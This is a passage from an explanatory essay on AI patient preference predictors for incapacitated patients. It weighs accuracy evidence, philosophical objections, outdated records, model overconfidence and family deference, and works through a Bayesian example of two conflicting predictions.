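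In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues also cite the interview-based digital twins of Park and colleagues, and say that 85 percent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so it can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68 percent. It also comes from general survey questions, not medical ones.

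All these tests compare predictions with what healthy or conscious people say about imagined situations. The Harborview researcher plans to check predictions with patients who recover, but that leaves out everyone who dies. Recovered patients may also see their treatment differently because they survived it. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people shortly before they are likely to lose capacity, and again if they recover. That would come closer to the real decision, though no test can show what S would say now.

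### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Some philosophers object to the population-based predictor even if it is accurate. Earp and colleagues attribute to Stephen John a strict version of this view, that decisions for a patient should rest only on reasons, values and evidence she would have considered herself. S might have thought about her faith, her marriage or her fear of dependence, but she would hardly have decided on the grounds that most women her age refuse tube feeding.

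One reply is that statistics can be evidence of what a patient wanted without being her reason for wanting it. We might use them as we use a blood test, to learn something about her that she has never thought about. This answers the factual question of what she wanted, but it doesn't help a patient who would have hated being treated as a typical member of her group. Earp and colleagues accept that people can have strong preferences about how others predict their wishes, and they propose making any predictor voluntary and letting people rule out particular kinds of data. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose also using predictors to improve decisions about a patient's best interests.

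The P4 is meant to avoid this objection by learning from S's own words. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it often fails to do so. Suppose a language model has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. If S's record shows that she does both but contains nothing about illness, the model may predict that she would refuse, and it may be right. Although this prediction uses her own data, it is no more based on her values than a prediction from her age would be.

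Earp and colleagues reply to a related complaint, that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. They point out that if a daughter reports that her father wants no treatment in a coma, doctors don't insist that she understand why. This is a good answer when the P4 has learned from something the patient said about the matter, since the daughter's report is also based on what her father said, but it doesn't cover the case of the horror films.

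People also disagree about what a predictor should predict. Someone with a morbid fear of needles might refuse an intravenous drug that she would otherwise want. Earp and colleagues say the P4 should identify the treatment that fits her deeper values, even if she would have refused it. This is humane, but it makes the tests above harder to interpret, because a model that correctly predicted her refusal would have failed by this standard. Someone also has to decide which refusals come from fear and which express a value, and as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, that can't be determined from behaviour alone.

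### Old messages and invented reasons

A person's record can mislead because it is old. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life preferences, which found that most patients' wishes stayed stable but about 30 percent changed unpredictably. People also write things they don't mean and present themselves selectively on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people often do the same when they discuss their wishes with doctors or family. They would let patients exclude old posts, and they note that a P4 could include material from recent weeks, while an advance directive (a document stating someone's treatment wishes) may be years out of date.

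Marchegiani objects that fine-tuning loses the information needed to judge a message's importance. A remark about never wanting to live on a machine means one thing if S made it to her husband last year after a funeral, and another if she made it as a joke at 17. Once a model has been trained on the remark, nobody can tell its date or context from the model's prediction. Giving important documents more weight doesn't solve this, because anyone who already knows which documents matter could read them instead.

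Language models can also write confidently about a patient when they have little information. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026) reports that GPT-4's stated confidence in its predictions was 75.6 after it had seen one of a patient's choices and about 79 after three or five. In Cheng's experiment, predictions based on five choices were barely more accurate than a coin toss. These were different studies, but a family that saw a confidence of 79 would probably expect more accurate predictions than that.

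Earp and colleagues agree that overconfidence needs fixing before any clinical use, and suggest that a P4 report its own uncertainty. They also argue that people could check the reasons it gives. For example, a P4 might predict that John wouldn't want to live without being able to communicate, and cite an email in which he told Jack so on 6 June 1990, after Jack's father had a stroke. The family could look for that email. If the only reason given were that John had always valued his independence, they would have nothing to check, and that reason could apply to almost anyone.

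Marchegiani argues that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) is unnecessary when a patient has left relevant statements, and unhelpful otherwise. Marchegiani instead proposes a *Patient Preference Retriever*, which would search the patient's record for such statements, such as an email, and show them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Relatives and clinicians would decide what the statements meant.

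The retriever is clearly better when S has left a few direct statements. But the argument doesn't cover records that contain useful evidence without any statement to quote. If S had made 28 choices between treatments, no single choice would show what she wanted now, but together they could show that she consistently gave up extra months of life to avoid disability. A model could use that pattern, which, unlike the horror films, would be evidence of her own priorities. This favours a P4 built from deliberate choices over one built from old emails.

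Critics also ask why hospitals shouldn't just encourage more people to write advance directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of effort have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning brings end-of-life care closer to patients' goals. Two of their critics, Ballantyne and Style, suggest using the P4 to draft a directive while the patient can still edit it. The patient could then correct the model's errors, which would address much of the worry about outdated messages and invented reasons. But this wouldn't help someone like S, who lost capacity without warning at 26.

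### Whether families would defer too readily

A predictor that gives a direct, numerical answer may be hard for a distressed family to resist. Relatives who disagree with it may also feel that they have to justify themselves. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to do this when they disagree with doctors, and that nobody would have to consult a P4 unless the patient had wanted it. They add that disagreeing with the predictor could help relatives notice when they are following their own wishes instead of the patient's.

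*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 people who had made such decisions. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many thought surrogates should control how decisions are made, and some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. These people don't seem inclined to defer to a machine, but they were discussing a hypothetical predictor. Relatives in an intensive care unit might react differently to a prediction about someone they love.

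Deciding for a patient often causes surrogates considerable distress, and a prediction might also relieve some of them by making them feel less alone with the decision. But a family can feel less responsible only by trusting the prediction to some extent, and that trust also creates the risk that they will defer to it.

### When the two predictors disagree

Suppose the population-based predictor gives a 25 percent chance that S would want tube feeding to continue, because 75 percent of similar women would refuse it. The personalised predictor puts the chance at 80 percent. Earp and colleagues imagine a disagreement of this kind, though the figures here are invented.

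The family asks what the 80 percent is based on and learns of a message that S sent to a friend two years ago. S's cousin had been in a vegetative state for months, and S wrote that she would want her own family to keep her alive. Suppose women who would want the feeding are 12 times as likely to write such a message as women who would refuse it. The odds that S would want it start at 1 to 3, and multiplying by 12 gives 4 to 1, or 80 percent. In that case the predictors don't really conflict. The first gives a reasonable estimate for someone we know nothing else about, and the second updates that estimate with what S wrote.

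Suppose instead that the message was a joke about a hospital drama, and that women who would want the feeding are only 1.5 times as likely to write it as women who would refuse. The odds that she would want the feeding become 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent, so refusal remains the better guess. The ratio would have to be above 3 to make continuing more likely than not. It depends on the date, the recipient and what prompted the message, so her husband and parents may be able to help estimate it even though they disagree about the decision.

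If the family can't find any relevant message, developers could retrain the personalised predictor on a stranger's record and ask the same question. If the answer stayed near 80 percent, that would show the prediction hadn't come from S's record. Developers could also remove individual messages to see which ones the prediction depends on. If the model had already learned from population surveys, the family shouldn't lower the 80 percent estimate on the grounds that most women would refuse, because that would count the same evidence twice.

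Evidence from other people could show which predictor to trust in general. Suppose researchers describe S's situation to 200 women who can still decide for themselves, and the predictors agree about 160 of them. Both are right about 128 of the 160. Of the 40 they disagree about, the personalised predictor is right about 28 and the population-based one about 12. Their overall accuracies, 78 and 70 percent, are fairly close, but the personalised predictor is right in 70 percent of the cases where they disagree. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison for women whose records contain as little about illness as S's does, because the personalised predictor could lose its advantage there.

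Even if the 70 percent figure were reliable, S's family would still have to decide. Stopping the feeding is irreversible, while continuing it could keep her alive for years in a condition she would have refused. Under substituted judgment, the family is supposed to choose as she would, but the standard doesn't specify how sure they need to be before they act.
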